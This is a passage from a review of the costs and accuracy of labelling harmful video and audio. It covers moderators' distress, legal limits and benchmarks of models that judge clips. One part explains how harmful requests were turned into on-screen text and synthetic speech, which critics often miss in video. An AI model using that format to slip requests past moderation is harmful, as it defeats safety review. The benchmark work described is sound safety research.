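| Display | Accuracy compared with no blur | Would feel emotionally drained by this work |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Fixed medium blur | −11.5 points | 30% |
| Fixed strong blur | −26.9 points | 19% |
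| Strong blur, adjustable with a slider | −4.5 points | 36% |
| Strong blur, lifted permanently by clicking on a spot | −1.6 points | 51% |
| Strong blur, lifted briefly by hovering over a spot | +0.4 points | 18% |

The three adjustable displays made no statistically significant difference to accuracy, and no display significantly changed working time. Hovering lowered emotional exhaustion, and the slider raised positive mood. These results are encouraging for a cheap measure, but the workers had seen only nine pictures and were predicting how a whole job would feel.

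A larger and more recent test, *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 309 people to view 32 images, most of them disturbing, in their original form, in greyscale or with a fixed blur. The groups did not differ significantly in mood, anxiety or the number of unwanted memories of the images during a five-minute reading task afterwards. People in the blur group said they had put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, which might explain why blurring didn't help.

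In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format. Seventy per cent chose the unaltered images, and half of those wanted to judge accurately. Most people who chose greyscale, and about half of those who chose blur, said the filter had softened the impact, but the measurements again showed no benefit. The people who chose filters had more distressing unwanted memories, perhaps because they were more sensitive to begin with. An employer who only asks moderators whether a filter helps could easily get the wrong answer.

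This study is the strongest of the three on random assignment and measurement, and I would put more weight on it than on the earlier gains in positive mood. But it doesn't rule out a benefit from hovering, because participants couldn't adjust the filter for each image. Few of them had ever worked as moderators, and they saw only still images.

The evidence on video comes from Lee and colleagues, who had 280 crowdworkers watch car crashes. Negative emotions rose significantly in the groups given blurred videos, greyscale videos or motivational messages. They didn't rise significantly in the groups given a cartoon filter or pleasant videos between the crashes. This doesn't show that those two measures work better than blur, since similar rises can fall on either side of the significance threshold. In interviews, participants thought that blur and the cartoon filter made them less accurate and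 that the pleasant videos slowed them down.

None of these experiments tested muting, so its effect on an annotator's distress is an open question.

### When protection hides the evidence

Any filter can remove the detail that decides the label. An annotator who mutes the rooftop clip won't hear "go on, fly". A puddle of blood can look like spilled water in greyscale. *Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (2022) warns that blurring often hides what a moderator needs to understand an image.

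Lewitzka and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy. On average, each group recognised more than 13 of the 14 clear violations. But the researchers had replaced images that people couldn't identify through the blur, or blurred them less, and they excluded participants who missed more than three of the violations. The result shows that a mild blur barely reduces accuracy on easy cases.

Annotators can also limit their exposure by reading the transcript first. If the words alone are plainly harmful, they can label the clip without playing it. Reading the transcript of ninety seconds of continuous speech takes about 57 seconds, so this saves time only if the transcript settles more than 63% of clips (57/90). If they skim it in 30 seconds, the threshold drops to a third. Reading first may also influence how they hear an ambiguous voice, and the team that relabelled MuTox opened the transcript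 only after listening.

A sensible compromise is to let annotators label a clip harmful from a protected view, but require them to watch it with full picture and sound before labeling it harmless. Most of the clips they see unprotected will then be harmless, so the rule spares them a lot of the worst material. It fails when context would excuse the clip, and it gives no protection when the harm is in the tone of voice or in the combination of sound and picture.

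### What breaks and turnover add to the hourly cost

Shorter shifts and rotation reduce exposure without hiding evidence. Gauthier and colleagues recommend limiting daily exposure, but also call for studies of the effects of such limits. The costs are easier to estimate. They can be included in the cost formula under "How long does it take to label a clip, compared with a text or an image?" by setting the wage w to the cost of an hour spent labelling, rather than an hour on the payroll.

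The following calculation is an illustration. Apart from the wage of 9.60 dollars used earlier, all the inputs are invented. An annotator is on the payroll for 1,920 hours a year, and replacing one who leaves costs 2,000 dollars. Breaks take up 10% of paid time on ordinary material and 25% on distressing material. Yearly turnover is 30% and 60%. (Moderators do leave because of the strain, according to *HateBuffer*, though it gives no rate. Job cuts such as those at TikTok and Meta, covered under "How well do models judge harmful video?", are a separate matter.)

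| | Ordinary material | Distressing material | Distressing material, four-hour daily cap, no other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labelling a year | 1,728 | 1,440 | 960 |
| Wages | $18,432 | $18,432 | $18,432 |
| Replacing people who leave | $600 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Counselling | – | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost per hour of labelling | $11.01 | $14.33 | $21.49 |

Protection raises the hourly cost by 30% in the second column, and about two thirds of the increase comes from the breaks. In the third column the cost nearly doubles, because the employer pays annotators for half a day when they label nothing. Rotation avoids most of that expense if annotators can spend the rest of the day on harmless material, though the employer then needs more people trained for the distressing work.

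These extra costs apply to distressing text as well, but they add more to the price of a video label because video takes longer to judge. This is true even if an hour of each is equally harmful. Suppose an annotator plays a ninety-second clip twice and decides in ten seconds. Moving from the first column to the second adds about 18 cents to the cost of her label. If she reads a transcript instead and takes just as long to decide, it adds about 6 cents.

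### Material that few people may label

Some material is off limits to ordinary annotators, whatever the employer pays. In the United States, knowingly possessing child sexual abuse material is a federal crime, with no general exception for research. Online platforms must report such material when they become aware of it. They have limited legal protection while handling it for that purpose, and must minimise the number of employees with access. A developer therefore can't send the clips to a crowdsourcing site or collect five judgements from students.

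The federal definition covers visual depictions, so this limit applies to images and video. A written description or a sound recording alone isn't covered, though other laws may apply. Two thirds of Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, and 17 of the 19 American moderators, had handled content showing physical or sexual abuse of children. Lewitzka and colleagues could not include illegal content in their experiments, so their results don't show whether filters help with some of the worst material moderators see.

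Private voice recordings also raise concerns about the speaker's privacy. Under European data protection law, a recording of an identifiable person is personal data, so a developer needs a legal basis to let an annotator hear it. In 2019, after press reports that contractors were listening to recordings from its Siri assistant, Apple suspended the practice. It then announced that it would use recordings only from customers who opted in, and that only its own employees would listen.

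Removing names from a chat log usually leaves its safety label unchanged. In audio, the voice itself can identify the speaker, and software that disguises it may also distort the pitch and stress that reveal a threat. A transcript protects the speaker better but loses the tone.

These limits add to the shortage of people who can judge a clip. Suppose an employer has 200 annotators. If one in ten understands the dialect in a set of recordings, one in four of those has clearance to hear private material, and half of those are willing to label threats, only two or three people are left. That is too few for three independent judgements and a tie-break, and each of them would have to listen to every clip.

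## How well do models judge harmful video?

An automated critic would avoid the shortage of human labelers, since nobody has to watch the clips it labels. Its accuracy and price both depend partly on what the developer sends it.

### What the critic receives

Before a critic judges a video, software usually picks out some frames and transcribes the speech. The model then receives the frames, the transcript, any title or caption, and a prompt containing the policy and a request for a verdict. Some models, including Google's Gemini, also accept the whole video file, which developers call native video. The file can preserve screams or a mocking laugh that a transcript leaves out, though the service may still process only some of the frames.

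Developers pay by the token, the small unit that a model breaks text, pictures and sound into. Pictures use many more tokens than words, so developers have a strong incentive to send fewer video frames.

Zhu and Gligorić (2026, *Paying for Too Many Tokens?*) measured how much money it saves to combine video frames into one image. They collected 900 TikTok videos, averaging 62 seconds, and had models guess which of 18 hashtags the creator had used, such as "dogs" or "skincare". At one frame per second, GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model) would cost about 34 cents per video. Sending 16 frames as a single grid image cost 0.7 cents, because the service caps the tokens for each image.

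Gemini lost little accuracy when it was given a grid instead of the full video. On 100 of the videos, it picked the creator's hashtag 87% of the time from the grid, and its kappa was within 0.05 of its full-video score. The grid used about 15% as many tokens. Native video uses around 281 tokens per second, while the grid uses a fixed number, so the grid uses fewer tokens for any video longer than about nine seconds.

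A hashtag describes a video's topic, which usually lasts for the whole clip, but a harmful act can be brief. Sixteen evenly spaced frames from a 62-second video are almost four seconds apart, so they would miss a two-second punch about half the time. Each frame also takes up only a sixteenth of the combined image, which makes small details harder to see.

Zhu and Gligorić also tried picking the frames where the picture changes most, usually at a cut. On TikTok videos, this did no better than picking evenly spaced frames. It could do worse on the rooftop clip, which might be one continuous shot. A boy stepping onto a parapet changes less of the picture than a sudden swing of the camera, so the software could easily pick frames from the swing instead.

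Adding video frames to a transcript doesn't always make a model more accurate. For the hashtags, GPT-4o-mini was right 71% of the time from either the transcript or the frames alone, and 82 to 83% of the time from both. But when it judged a character's mood in clips from the sitcom *Friends*, it was right 61% of the time from the transcript alone and at most 59% of the time when it also had the frames.

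A model that labels single videos with high accuracy can still misestimate how common a label is across a whole collection. GPT-4o-mini labelled 10.7% of the TikTok videos "funnyvideos" when only 5.0% had that hashtag. Correcting the estimate with 100 reference labels lowered it to 7.0%. Someone who uses a critic to measure how common harassment is on a platform could make the same kind of error and would need some human labels to detect it.

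### Professional reviewers and models on 1,500 videos

The most direct comparison of price and accuracy comes from advertising. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi et al., 2025) tested six models on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The videos cover three subjects that some advertisers avoid: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and content for children. Professional reviewers judged 55% of the videos "risky" in this sense.

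Reviewers and models judged only the first 60 seconds of each video. All the models received the title, description, thumbnail and transcript. The Gemini models also received the video file, while the GPT and Llama models received frames taken at shot changes.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on death and injury | Cost of all 1,500 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.64 | $419 |
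| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.72 | $25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 | $28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.95 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 | $459 |
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | $974 |

The two best models cost 28 and 56 dollars, so people were 17 to 35 times as expensive. The models had an F1 score of 0.91, against 0.98 for people. Based on the precision and recall in each category, Gemini 2.0 Flash got about 173 of the 1,500 videos wrong and the human reviewers about 38.

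Most of Gemini's errors were false alarms. It missed about 19 risky videos, slightly fewer than the human reviewers did, but it flagged around 154 of the 677 safe ones. Its false-positive rate was about 23%, compared with 2% for the reviewers.

At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 videos on a platform were risky, Gemini would catch 98 of them and wrongly flag nearly 2,300 safe ones, so about 4% of its flags would be right. It might wrongly flag a smaller share of safe videos among ordinary uploads, because the safe videos in this collection may be harder to judge than random ones.

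Levi and colleagues suggest using a model as a first filter and having people check only the videos it flags. In the same example, people would review about 2,400 videos instead of 10,000. At the study's prices, the bill would fall from about $6,500 to $1,900, including $375 for the model. If the model and the reviewers make independent mistakes, the two steps would still catch 95% of the risky videos.

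#### Separate questions

Some of the false alarms may come from how the researchers scored the model's answers. For each category, they asked a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video features alcohol, and counted the video as risky if the model answered yes to any of them. Small error rates add up under this rule. If a category has ten questions and the model wrongly answers yes to each 2% of the time, it will flag about 18% of safe videos, assuming the errors are independent.

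Asking separate questions probably also raised the price. Gemini 2.0 Flash used about 460,000 video tokens per clip, though a minute of video needs only about 17,000 at the rate Zhu and Gligorić measured. That suggests Levi and colleagues sent each clip again for every question. Putting all the questions into one request could make the model far cheaper, just as crowdwork became cheaper when workers answered 52 questions after one viewing. Those workers overlooked more, and Levi and colleagues didn't test whether the model would too.

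#### What the pictures added

Pictures and sound mattered most in the death and injury category, where Gemini 2.0 Flash reached an F1 of 0.79 with only text and 0.91 with the full input. GPT-4o scored 0.77 with only text and 0.76 with frames added. Levi and colleagues suggest that Gemini may understand video better because it receives the whole file, or that GPT-4o may be better at working from text. These explanations are hard to separate because the models differ in more than their input.

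In the other two categories, text alone did almost as well as all the streams together. GPT-4o's overall F1 was 0.87 either way, although text and transcripts accounted for only $38 of its $419 cost. This fits the reviewers' report that 89% of the risky videos had signs of risk in more than one stream, so a model could often get the answer from whichever stream was easiest.

#### How far the result carries over to harm

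Most of these questions are about what a video contains. A wine tasting features alcohol whether or not it harms anyone, and a bedtime story counts as "risky" only because some advertisers can't or won't target children. The rooftop clip is much harder to judge, because the verdict depends on whether a laugh and three words amount to encouragement. The researchers also excluded extremely graphic videos. An F1 of 0.91 therefore probably overstates how well these models would apply a safety policy.

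Levi and colleagues describe errors that show how much the models relied on single words. All six classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. Two did the same with a video titled "grass dealer", which was about a lawn care company, and the Gemini models labelled adult content about sex toys as content for children. The models generally did worse on videos that weren't in English. In one case the models were right because they recognised a fictional serial killer from the series *Dexter*, and a senior colleague later corrected the human reviewer's mistaken label.

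That correction also shows how the study arrived at the human score of 0.98. A senior team member checked a sample of the reviews, and the score measures how well the reviews agreed with that check. Someone checking a colleague's verdict will probably disagree with it less often than someone judging the video afresh. All of the researchers work at Zefr, a brand-safety company, so they have a commercial interest in finding that its reviewers are accurate and that models can reduce the cost of review.

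The models are now several generations old. The gap between people and the best current model may well be smaller, especially on false alarms.

### When annotators disagree about the right answer

When people label the same videos independently, they agree much less than Zefr's figures suggest. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) examines how much harmful content TikTok shows to accounts registered to people aged 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden. The researchers planned to have a model label thousands of videos, so they first tested four models on 300.

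For each country, two native speakers independently labelled 100 videos using 13 categories based on TikTok's public guidelines. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.42 in France, 0.48 in Sweden and 0.65 in Italy. Overall, the pairs agreed on 80% of the videos. They discussed the other 59 and settled on one reference label for each.

The strongest model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers tested with three kinds of input:

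| Input | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption and transcript | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Native video without the caption | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Eight frames, caption and transcript | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Even with its best input, the model missed 48 of the 100 harmful videos and flagged 24 of the 190 harmless ones. It returned no usable verdict on the rest. Of the other three models, GPT-4o-mini with eight frames did best, with a kappa of 0.29.

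Captions may explain why eight frames did better than a whole video in the table. The prompt for native video withheld the caption, which can reveal that a stunt is a joke or that a product is for sale, and told the model to judge the video alone. The table therefore doesn't show that eight frames are better. A fair test would provide the same caption in both cases.

Text alone did far worse here than in Levi and colleagues' study, where it gave F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.87, probably because the material was different. A video about whisky tends to mention whisky, but nudity and sexually suggestive content often go unmentioned. About two thirds of the harmful videos in the Italian and Swedish samples involved such content. In the French sample, dangerous activities and challenges were the largest group.

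#### What human disagreement does to a critic's score

A critic's score measures how often it matches the reference labels, and some of those labels are contestable. If two annotators disagree about whether a dance is too suggestive for minors, they still have to discuss it and settle on one label. Whether the critic's answer counts as correct then depends on which annotator gave way. Training the critic to copy such decisions could raise its score without making it any better at recognising harm.

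Saffari and Pierri therefore compare Gemini's kappa with the annotators' and find that it was 69 to 74% as high in each country. They argue that the annotators' agreement limits how well a model can score, because a model can't agree with the reference labels more than the annotators agree with each other. This would explain why Gemini did worst in France, where the annotators disagreed most.

The real ceiling is higher than that. Suppose that each annotator is wrong on a share e of the videos and that their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

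$$2e(1-e) = 0.197 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx 0.11$$

A critic that was always right would thus agree with each annotator on 89% of the videos, even though the annotators agree with each other on only 80%. It could agree even more often with labels they had settled together. On the same assumptions, Gemini was wrong on about 25% of the videos, more than twice the 11% for each annotator.

The assumptions favor the annotators because the calculation doesn't count errors where both misread the guidelines in the same way and so agree on the wrong answer. The annotators were graduate students rather than professional moderators, and TikTok doesn't publish the exact thresholds its own moderators use.

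Differences in human agreement also prevent a direct comparison between Zefr's scores and the TikTok scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash's results in the Zefr study work out to a kappa of about 0.76, while the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.42 on TikTok. The TikTok questions were vaguer, and the people who supplied the answers agreed less about them, so the lower score is unlikely to mean that the newer model is worse at judging video.

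People disagree about video partly because different kinds of annotators judge it differently. The eight-frame format follows earlier work by Jo, Wesołowska and Wojcieszak, who gave GPT-4-Turbo fourteen frames, a thumbnail and text from each of about 19,000 YouTube videos and compared its labels with those of crowdworkers. The YouTube harm dataset from this line of work keeps the labels from each kind of annotator separate, which is more useful than merging them because a developer can see whose judgement the critic matches when annotators differ. A critic that mostly agrees with crowdworkers may be unsuitable for a policy that trained reviewers interpret differently.

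#### The same model with different input

Saffari and Pierri then labelled more than 5,000 other videos with Gemini 2.5 Flash, once from native video and once from eight frames with text. The two sets of labels differed on about one video in six (kappa 0.61). The model flagged 34% of the videos in native form and 30% from frames with text. It flagged more videos for nudity and for graphic or sexually suggestive content when given native video, and more for bullying when given frames with text. Nobody labelled these videos by hand, so it's unclear which set is more accurate.

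Both sets together cost about 50 dollars, or roughly half a cent per verdict. At that price, a developer could afford to run both and have people review only the videos with contradictory verdicts, about 17% of the total. This wouldn't catch harmful videos that the model misses both times.

Google's safety filter blocked about 1.1% of the videos, so the model returned no verdict on them. The rate was highest, at nearly 5%, for videos found by searching for nudity. A missing verdict is less dangerous than a wrong one if the developer notices it, but anyone who drops the blocked videos will undercount the most explicit material.

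The model's errors also affect the audit's main results. In the French test sample, half of its flags were wrong and it caught a third of the harmful videos. If the same rates held for the other French videos, the real share of harmful content would be about 1.5 times what the model reported. The factor would be 1.34 in Italy and 1.21 in Sweden. These corrections rest on fewer than 100 videos per country, which makes the ranking of countries less certain.

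### Why one benchmark found only 42% recall on video

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 critics, a mix of general-purpose and guardrail models. On average, they caught 86% of unsafe requests in text, 90% in audio and 89% in images, but only 42% in video alone. When requests combined text, video and audio, the critics caught 93%. Wang and colleagues conclude that video is the hardest modality to moderate for safety.

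That conclusion is too broad, because nothing harmful happens in the video-only clips. They come from *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which converted the key phrases of 972 harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud, into other formats. The image-only and video-only versions show the phrase as text, and in the audio version a synthetic voice reads it out. The low score therefore shows that critics often miss a written request in a video, even though they usually catch the same request in a still image.

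Illegible writing doesn't explain the difference, because Pan and colleagues ran text recognition on the clips and corrected the clips until the software could read every phrase. Perhaps the critics process video frames at a lower resolution than still images, or treat a clip with no accompanying question as something to describe. Wang and colleagues didn't test either explanation. The weakness matters for platforms, since many short videos put their message in on-screen text, but it is little evidence of how well the critics judge filmed violence.

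In the items that use all three streams, the voice, the picture and the text repeat the same harmful request, so a critic can catch it from the sound alone. The 93% for these items is therefore not evidence that models understand how sound and picture combine.

#### Blank clips and harmless videos

Even the 42% average is too favourable, because two of the critics often flagged blank clips. Wang and colleagues tested whether verdicts depended on the content by replacing unsafe clips with blank ones of the same length, frame rate and size. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small general-purpose model, flagged 50% of the blank clips, and MultiGuard, a guardrail model, flagged 55%. These two also had the highest recall on the video-only clips, at 100% and 98%. Without them, the average falls to 31%.

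The other 11 critics that could take video flagged no more than 2% of the blank clips. Silence caused more trouble. Ten of the 15 critics flagged 2% or less of the silent recordings, but Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged all of them and MultiGuard 84%. MiniCPM-o-4.5, another general-purpose model, flagged none until the researchers trained it as a guardrail, and then it flagged 96%. (How developers train guardrail models is covered under "Can labels made by models replace human ones in training data?".)

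A better guide to ordinary video is SafeWatch, a set of 1,315 videos that Wang and colleagues took from earlier research. It includes harmless videos, and the average F1 was 0.84. The table compares that score with the results on written requests, harmless videos and blank clips:

| Critic | F1 on SafeWatch | Recall on requests written in a video | Flagged ordinary questions about harmless videos | Flagged blank clips |
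|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 31% | 14% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.76 | 65% | 2% | 0% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 0.85 | 26% | 5% | 2% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 0.97 | 8% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.90 | 100% | 44% | 50% |
| MultiGuard | 0.48 | 98% | 0% | 55% |

GuardReasoner-Omni-7B ranks first on SafeWatch but last on written requests. It also flags almost half of the ordinary questions about harmless videos, which would make it useless as an unsupervised filter on most platforms. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B gets an F1 of 0.90 on SafeWatch even though it flags half of all blank clips, so a high F1 on SafeWatch doesn't prove that a critic can recognize what a video shows.

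OmniGuard-7B, which belongs to the guardrail family in the paper behind the rooftop example, is more useful because it rarely flags harmless material and scores close to the average on SafeWatch. MiMo-V2.5, a large general-purpose model from Xiaomi, raises the fewest false alarms among the critics that catch most of the written requests. A developer choosing between them would need to know how much on-screen text the videos contain and how many false alarms the human reviewers can handle.

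Suspicious wording can also cause false alarms. Wang and colleagues paired harmless videos with harmless but suspicious-sounding instructions, such as a request for a tutorial on how to achieve the condition shown in the video. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 59% of these pairs, compared with 14% for ordinary questions about harmless videos. MiMo-V2.5 flagged 13% of the suspicious-sounding pairs.

#### Harm that only a combination reveals

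None of these video tests isolates cases where harmless words become hateful because of the picture shown with them, like the remark about rabbits over a picture of families. The closest test in the benchmark uses 150 pairs of text and still images that are safe separately but unsafe together. The critics caught 39% of these pairs on average, with Gemini 2.5 Flash catching 71% and OmniGuard-7B catching 8%.

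Video is unlikely to be easier to judge than still pairs. The critic has to match a remark with the right moment in the footage, and it may not receive the frame that shows that moment. For a model like Gemini 2.5 Flash, the 71% recall on still pairs is a reasonable guess at the upper limit for video, but only a test on real clips could confirm that.

#### Tests of newer models

Most results for newer models come from other tasks. Pan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash would comply with harmful requests, not whether they could judge harmful video. Zhu and Gligorić repeated their labelling experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.3 and saw similar trends, but those experiments concerned topics and moods. In the Zefr study, moving from Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash raised F1 by only 0.01, which hints that a newer model doesn't automatically judge video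 much better. However, a single comparison between two small models is weak evidence, especially about the largest models of late 2026.

A developer can find out at modest cost how well models judge video under a particular policy. At the Zefr study's price of 65 cents per review, having three people judge each of 500 clips would cost about 975 dollars. Running several current models on the same clips would probably add less than that. The clips should include many harmless ones, because critics have differed more in their false-positive rates than in their recall on ordinary harmful video.

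### Automated review at Meta and TikTok

In 2026, Meta and TikTok replaced moderators with automated review for some of this work. Meta claims its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people do, but staff have criticised the change.

Meta doesn't break its figure down by modality, so the figure can't show how well the systems judge video. Suppose a platform reviews 900 comments and 100 videos, and people get 5% of each wrong. They make 45 mistakes on comments and 5 on videos, or 50 in all. If automated review gets 4% of the comments and 7.5% of the videos wrong, it makes 36 mistakes on comments and 7.5 on videos, or 43.5 in all. The total falls by 13% even though mistakes on video rise by half.

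The total number of mistakes also combines harmless posts wrongly removed with harmful posts missed. It can fall even when a system misses more harmful posts, as long as the system wrongly removes far fewer harmless ones. That change would help a user whose holiday video is restored, but hurt another whose child sees the cartoon with the spliced-in scene.

The claim goes further than the Zefr results would support. Zefr's reviewers made about 38 mistakes on 1,500 videos, so a system with 13% fewer would make about 33. The best models in that study made more than 150. But Meta's moderators may be easier to outperform than Zefr's reviewers. Moderators at Google often watched only parts of a video, and a model that processes the whole file could catch violations in the parts they skipped.

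To check such a claim for video, an outside researcher would need separate rates of missed violations and wrongful removals for video alone, and would need to know who supplied the correct answers. Experts who watch each sampled video in full would give a more reliable count than moderators who skip through it. A platform that has let most of its moderators go will still have to pay for these experts.

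## Can models hear harm that is not in the words?

An automated critic for speech can either read a transcript or listen to the recording. In the first design, a speech recogniser turns the sound into text and a text model judges that text against the policy. This is convenient because the same model can also judge comments and captions. In the second design, an audio model receives the recording itself. An encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers that can reflect pitch, loudness and voice quality as well as words, and the model bases its judgement on those numbers.

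Three invented clips show how the designs differ:

| Clip | Critic that reads the transcript | Critic that listens |
|---|---|---|
| "You're a genius", said with a sneer to a player who has just lost | Reads a compliment and passes it | Receives the sneer |
| "I know which bus you take", whispered | Reads a sentence that could be friendly, if the recogniser catches the whisper at all | Receives the whisper, but has to connect it with the words |
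| A scream, no words | Receives an empty transcript, or words that the recogniser made up | Receives the scream, but has to tell an attack from a horror game |

A critic that listens to the audio has better evidence in all three cases, but may not use it. Many audio models started as text models that developers later trained on sound, so they may pick out the words and ignore the rest of the sound. Training on harmful speech doesn't guarantee good results, since the best detector for the ToxicTone clips reached an F1 of only 64%.

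### Do audio models use the tone?

In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) had five audio models name a speaker's emotion from a list. In one part of the test, actors read neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotional voices, so only the tone could reveal the emotion. The models were right 17 to 35% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

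The models did no better on sarcastic lines from television. The best one scored 38.5% from the sound alone, slightly below the 39% it would have scored by always naming the most common emotion. On laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds, the models scored 16 to 23%, while always naming the most common emotion would have scored 33%. Some of the reference answers for the wordless sounds are doubtful because the sounds come from IEMOCAP, a dataset whose annotators often disagreed about emotion, but that can't explain why the models did worse than a fixed answer.

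A newer test asks models to choose a reply instead of naming an emotion. For *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) used speech software to voice 189 sentences, each in two contrasting emotions, such as anger and sadness. They wrote a suitable reply to each version. The model heard each version separately and chose between the two replies. A model that ignores tone makes the same choice for both versions, so it scores 50%.

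The researchers also tried an easier task, in which the model received both versions and matched them to the replies. Guessing would again score 50%. In half the tests, the prompt told the model to pay attention to emotion and tone:

| Model | One version | One version, with the hint | Both versions | Both versions, with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 65% | 84% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 60% | 81% | 86% |
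| GPT-4o | 54% | 54% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 50% | 47% | 52% | 54% |

Five people who heard one version at a time scored between 62% and 100% on a sample. The Gemini models can clearly distinguish an angry reading from a sad one, but they make little use of the difference when given only one. A moderation critic receives only one version. A developer could create a second by having speech software read the same words in a neutral voice, then ask the critic which recording sounds more threatening. Miller and colleagues didn't test this, and it would make each verdict more expensive.

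Two separate questions tested why the models failed. In one, each model had to name the emotion it heard. In the other, a written note gave the emotion, and the model had to choose the right reply. When Gemini 3 Pro answered both correctly, it still chose the wrong reply from the recording in 26% of cases. It might do better if the developer first asked it to describe the tone and then gave it that description along with the words. This would help GPT-4o less, because it more often failed to recognise the emotion.

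Longer conversations were harder still. Miller and colleagues kept the words the same but changed when the user became frustrated, and the right reply depended on what had caused the frustration. Every model scored between 47 and 55% when given one conversation at a time, while people scored 88 to 92%. A critic would need the same skill to notice when friendly teasing in a voice chat turns into bullying.

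Gemini 3 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro in every column of the table, so newer models may have closed part of the gap.

### Agreement with listeners about content and delivery

Developers of voice assistants already use audio models instead of people to compare spoken replies. In *Hearing Between the Lines*, Chandra, Miller and colleagues (2026) measured how well these models agree with people. Human raters compared pairs of replies from two collections, judging content and delivery separately. They could prefer either reply, call both good or call both bad, so random guessing gives 25% agreement.

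All three automated judges in the table used Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Judge | SpeakBench: content | SpeakBench: delivery | S2S-Arena: content | S2S-Arena: delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listens to the recording | 63% | 21% | 59% | 38% |
| Reads the transcript | 60% | 30% | 57% | 35% |
| Reads the transcript and a description of the sound | 63% | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| Human raters, compared with each other | 76% | 82% | 73% | 75% |

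People agreed with each other at least as much about delivery as about content, but the automated judges did much worse on delivery than on content. On SpeakBench, the model given the audio matched people's judgments of delivery less often than the model given only the words.

The third judge combines the two designs. Separate software measures features such as pitch, energy and emotion and writes the results next to the transcript. A text model then judges the whole document. For safety work, the software could also write down events such as a scream, and a moderator could check each entry against the recording. The combination did best on delivery but still fell far below human agreement. It scored 48% on S2S-Arena, where raters called both deliveries bad in about 55% of the pairs, so a judge that always gave that answer would have scored higher.

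An audio model's explanation isn't proof that it heard anything. *ParaS2S* (2025) tried audio models as judges and reported that they tended to invent features of the voice from the words. A critic might therefore report a "hostile tone" only because the sentence mentions a knife.

Audio models can rank systems well and still judge individual clips poorly. *AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used audio models to rank 13 voice systems, and the best ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with human preferences. But GPT-4o's audio model correctly picked the faster of two clips 47% of the time, compared with 78% for people. In 49% of the pairs, it chose the second clip in both orders. Giving it worked examples and joining the clips into one recording raised its accuracy only to 55%. Errors can cancel out when a developer averages hundreds of verdicts to rank systems, but not when a single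 verdict decides a clip's safety label.

#### Whispers and apparent age

*ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two clips better matched a description of the voice, such as "whispering". The models could also call a tie. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about speaking style 84% of the time when both clips had the same words, but only 37% of the time when the words differed. People scored 86% with the same words and 85% with different words. Clips in a moderation queue almost always have different words, so the 37% figure is more relevant.

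Gemini also rarely called a tie when both clips or neither matched the style. It did so 18% of the time, compared with 85% for people. An automated critic with the same tendency could label ordinary voices as menacing if it were prompted to check for menace.

A speaker's apparent age can also affect whether a remark is judged harmful. "You're cute, which school do you go to?" may be harmless between classmates but alarming when an adult says it to a child. On age comparisons, Gemini was right 57% of the time and people were right 53% of the time. The human raters agreed poorly (kappa 0.37), so more human labels might not make a critic much more reliable. A platform that has checked its users' ages should use that information rather than guess from the voice.

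### ToxiAlert-Bench: training a model on delivery

The general models in these tests had no special training to recognise a harmful tone. In *Beyond Content*, Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026) built ToxiAlert-Bench to provide examples. It contains 61 hours of English audio in 32,561 clips, labelled by the kind of harm and whether it comes from the words, the delivery or both.

The counts below assume that the harm in every harmful synthetic clip comes from delivery alone, as the researchers intended:

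| Source of harm | Real recordings | Synthetic speech | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 6,953 | 0 | 6,953 |
| Delivery only | 320 | 6,408 | 6,728 |
| Both | 2,551 | 0 | 2,551 |
| Harmless | 9,921 | 6,408 | 16,329 |
| Total | 19,745 | 12,816 | 32,561 |

About 95% of the clips that are harmful by delivery alone are therefore synthetic.

The real recordings come from eight existing speech collections, including audiobooks, celebrity interviews and scenes from *Friends*. Two audio models screened about 297,000 recordings and gave an initial judgement of whether each was harmful, in what way and why. GPT-4o turned these judgements into structured labels. If the two models agreed, a person briefly checked their judgements; otherwise, an annotator relabelled the clip.

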